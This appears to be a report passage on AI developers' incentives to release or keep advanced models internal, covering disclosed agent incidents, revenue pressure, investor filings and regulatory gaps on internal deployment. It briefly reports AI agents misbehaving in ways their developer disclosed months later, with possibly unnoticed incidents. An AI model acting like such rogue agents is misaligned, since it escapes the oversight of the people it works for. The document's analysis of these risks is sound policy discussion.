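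By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most were from May or June, so the public typically learned of them months later. The list can include only cases that OpenAI noticed, so it can't be used to work out how many accidents stay hidden.

An unreleased model carries the same risk if its developer lets it use the internet. An accident becomes more likely as its agents do more work, just as a crash became more likely as the F-117 flew more hours. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping the model off outside networks, but the model would then be less useful for many tasks.

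### Reasons to announce and reasons to stay quiet

Money is the strongest reason to release a model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that more revenue pays for more compute, which a developer needs to build the next model. By his figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. A company that stopped selling would have to find another way to pay for data centres that cost billions of dollars.

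Keeping a discovery secret also risks losing credit for it, which usually goes to whoever announces it first. OpenAI and the mathematicians it had heard about both hurried to publish their work on fluids for this reason. The researchers interviewed in 2026 also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

Companies also face pressure from investors to disclose. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document an American company submits before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Potential shareholders learned of an internal development that customers could not have seen.

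But a developer that stays quiet gives rivals nothing to distil and less reason to hurry. It can also use its scarce chips for research instead of serving customers. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of doing AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group, not settled company policy.

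The commercial argument is weaker than it appears, because a company does not have to sell its best model, only one that is slightly better or cheaper than its competitors' products. Revenue from that model can pay for a stronger one that the company keeps for its own research, and serving customers gives it a plausible explanation for the chips and electricity it uses.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that current law requires little disclosure of internal use and imposes most of its obligations only when a company releases a model. A state-run project would have no customers or shareholders to impress, but its government would still have to use the model to benefit from it.
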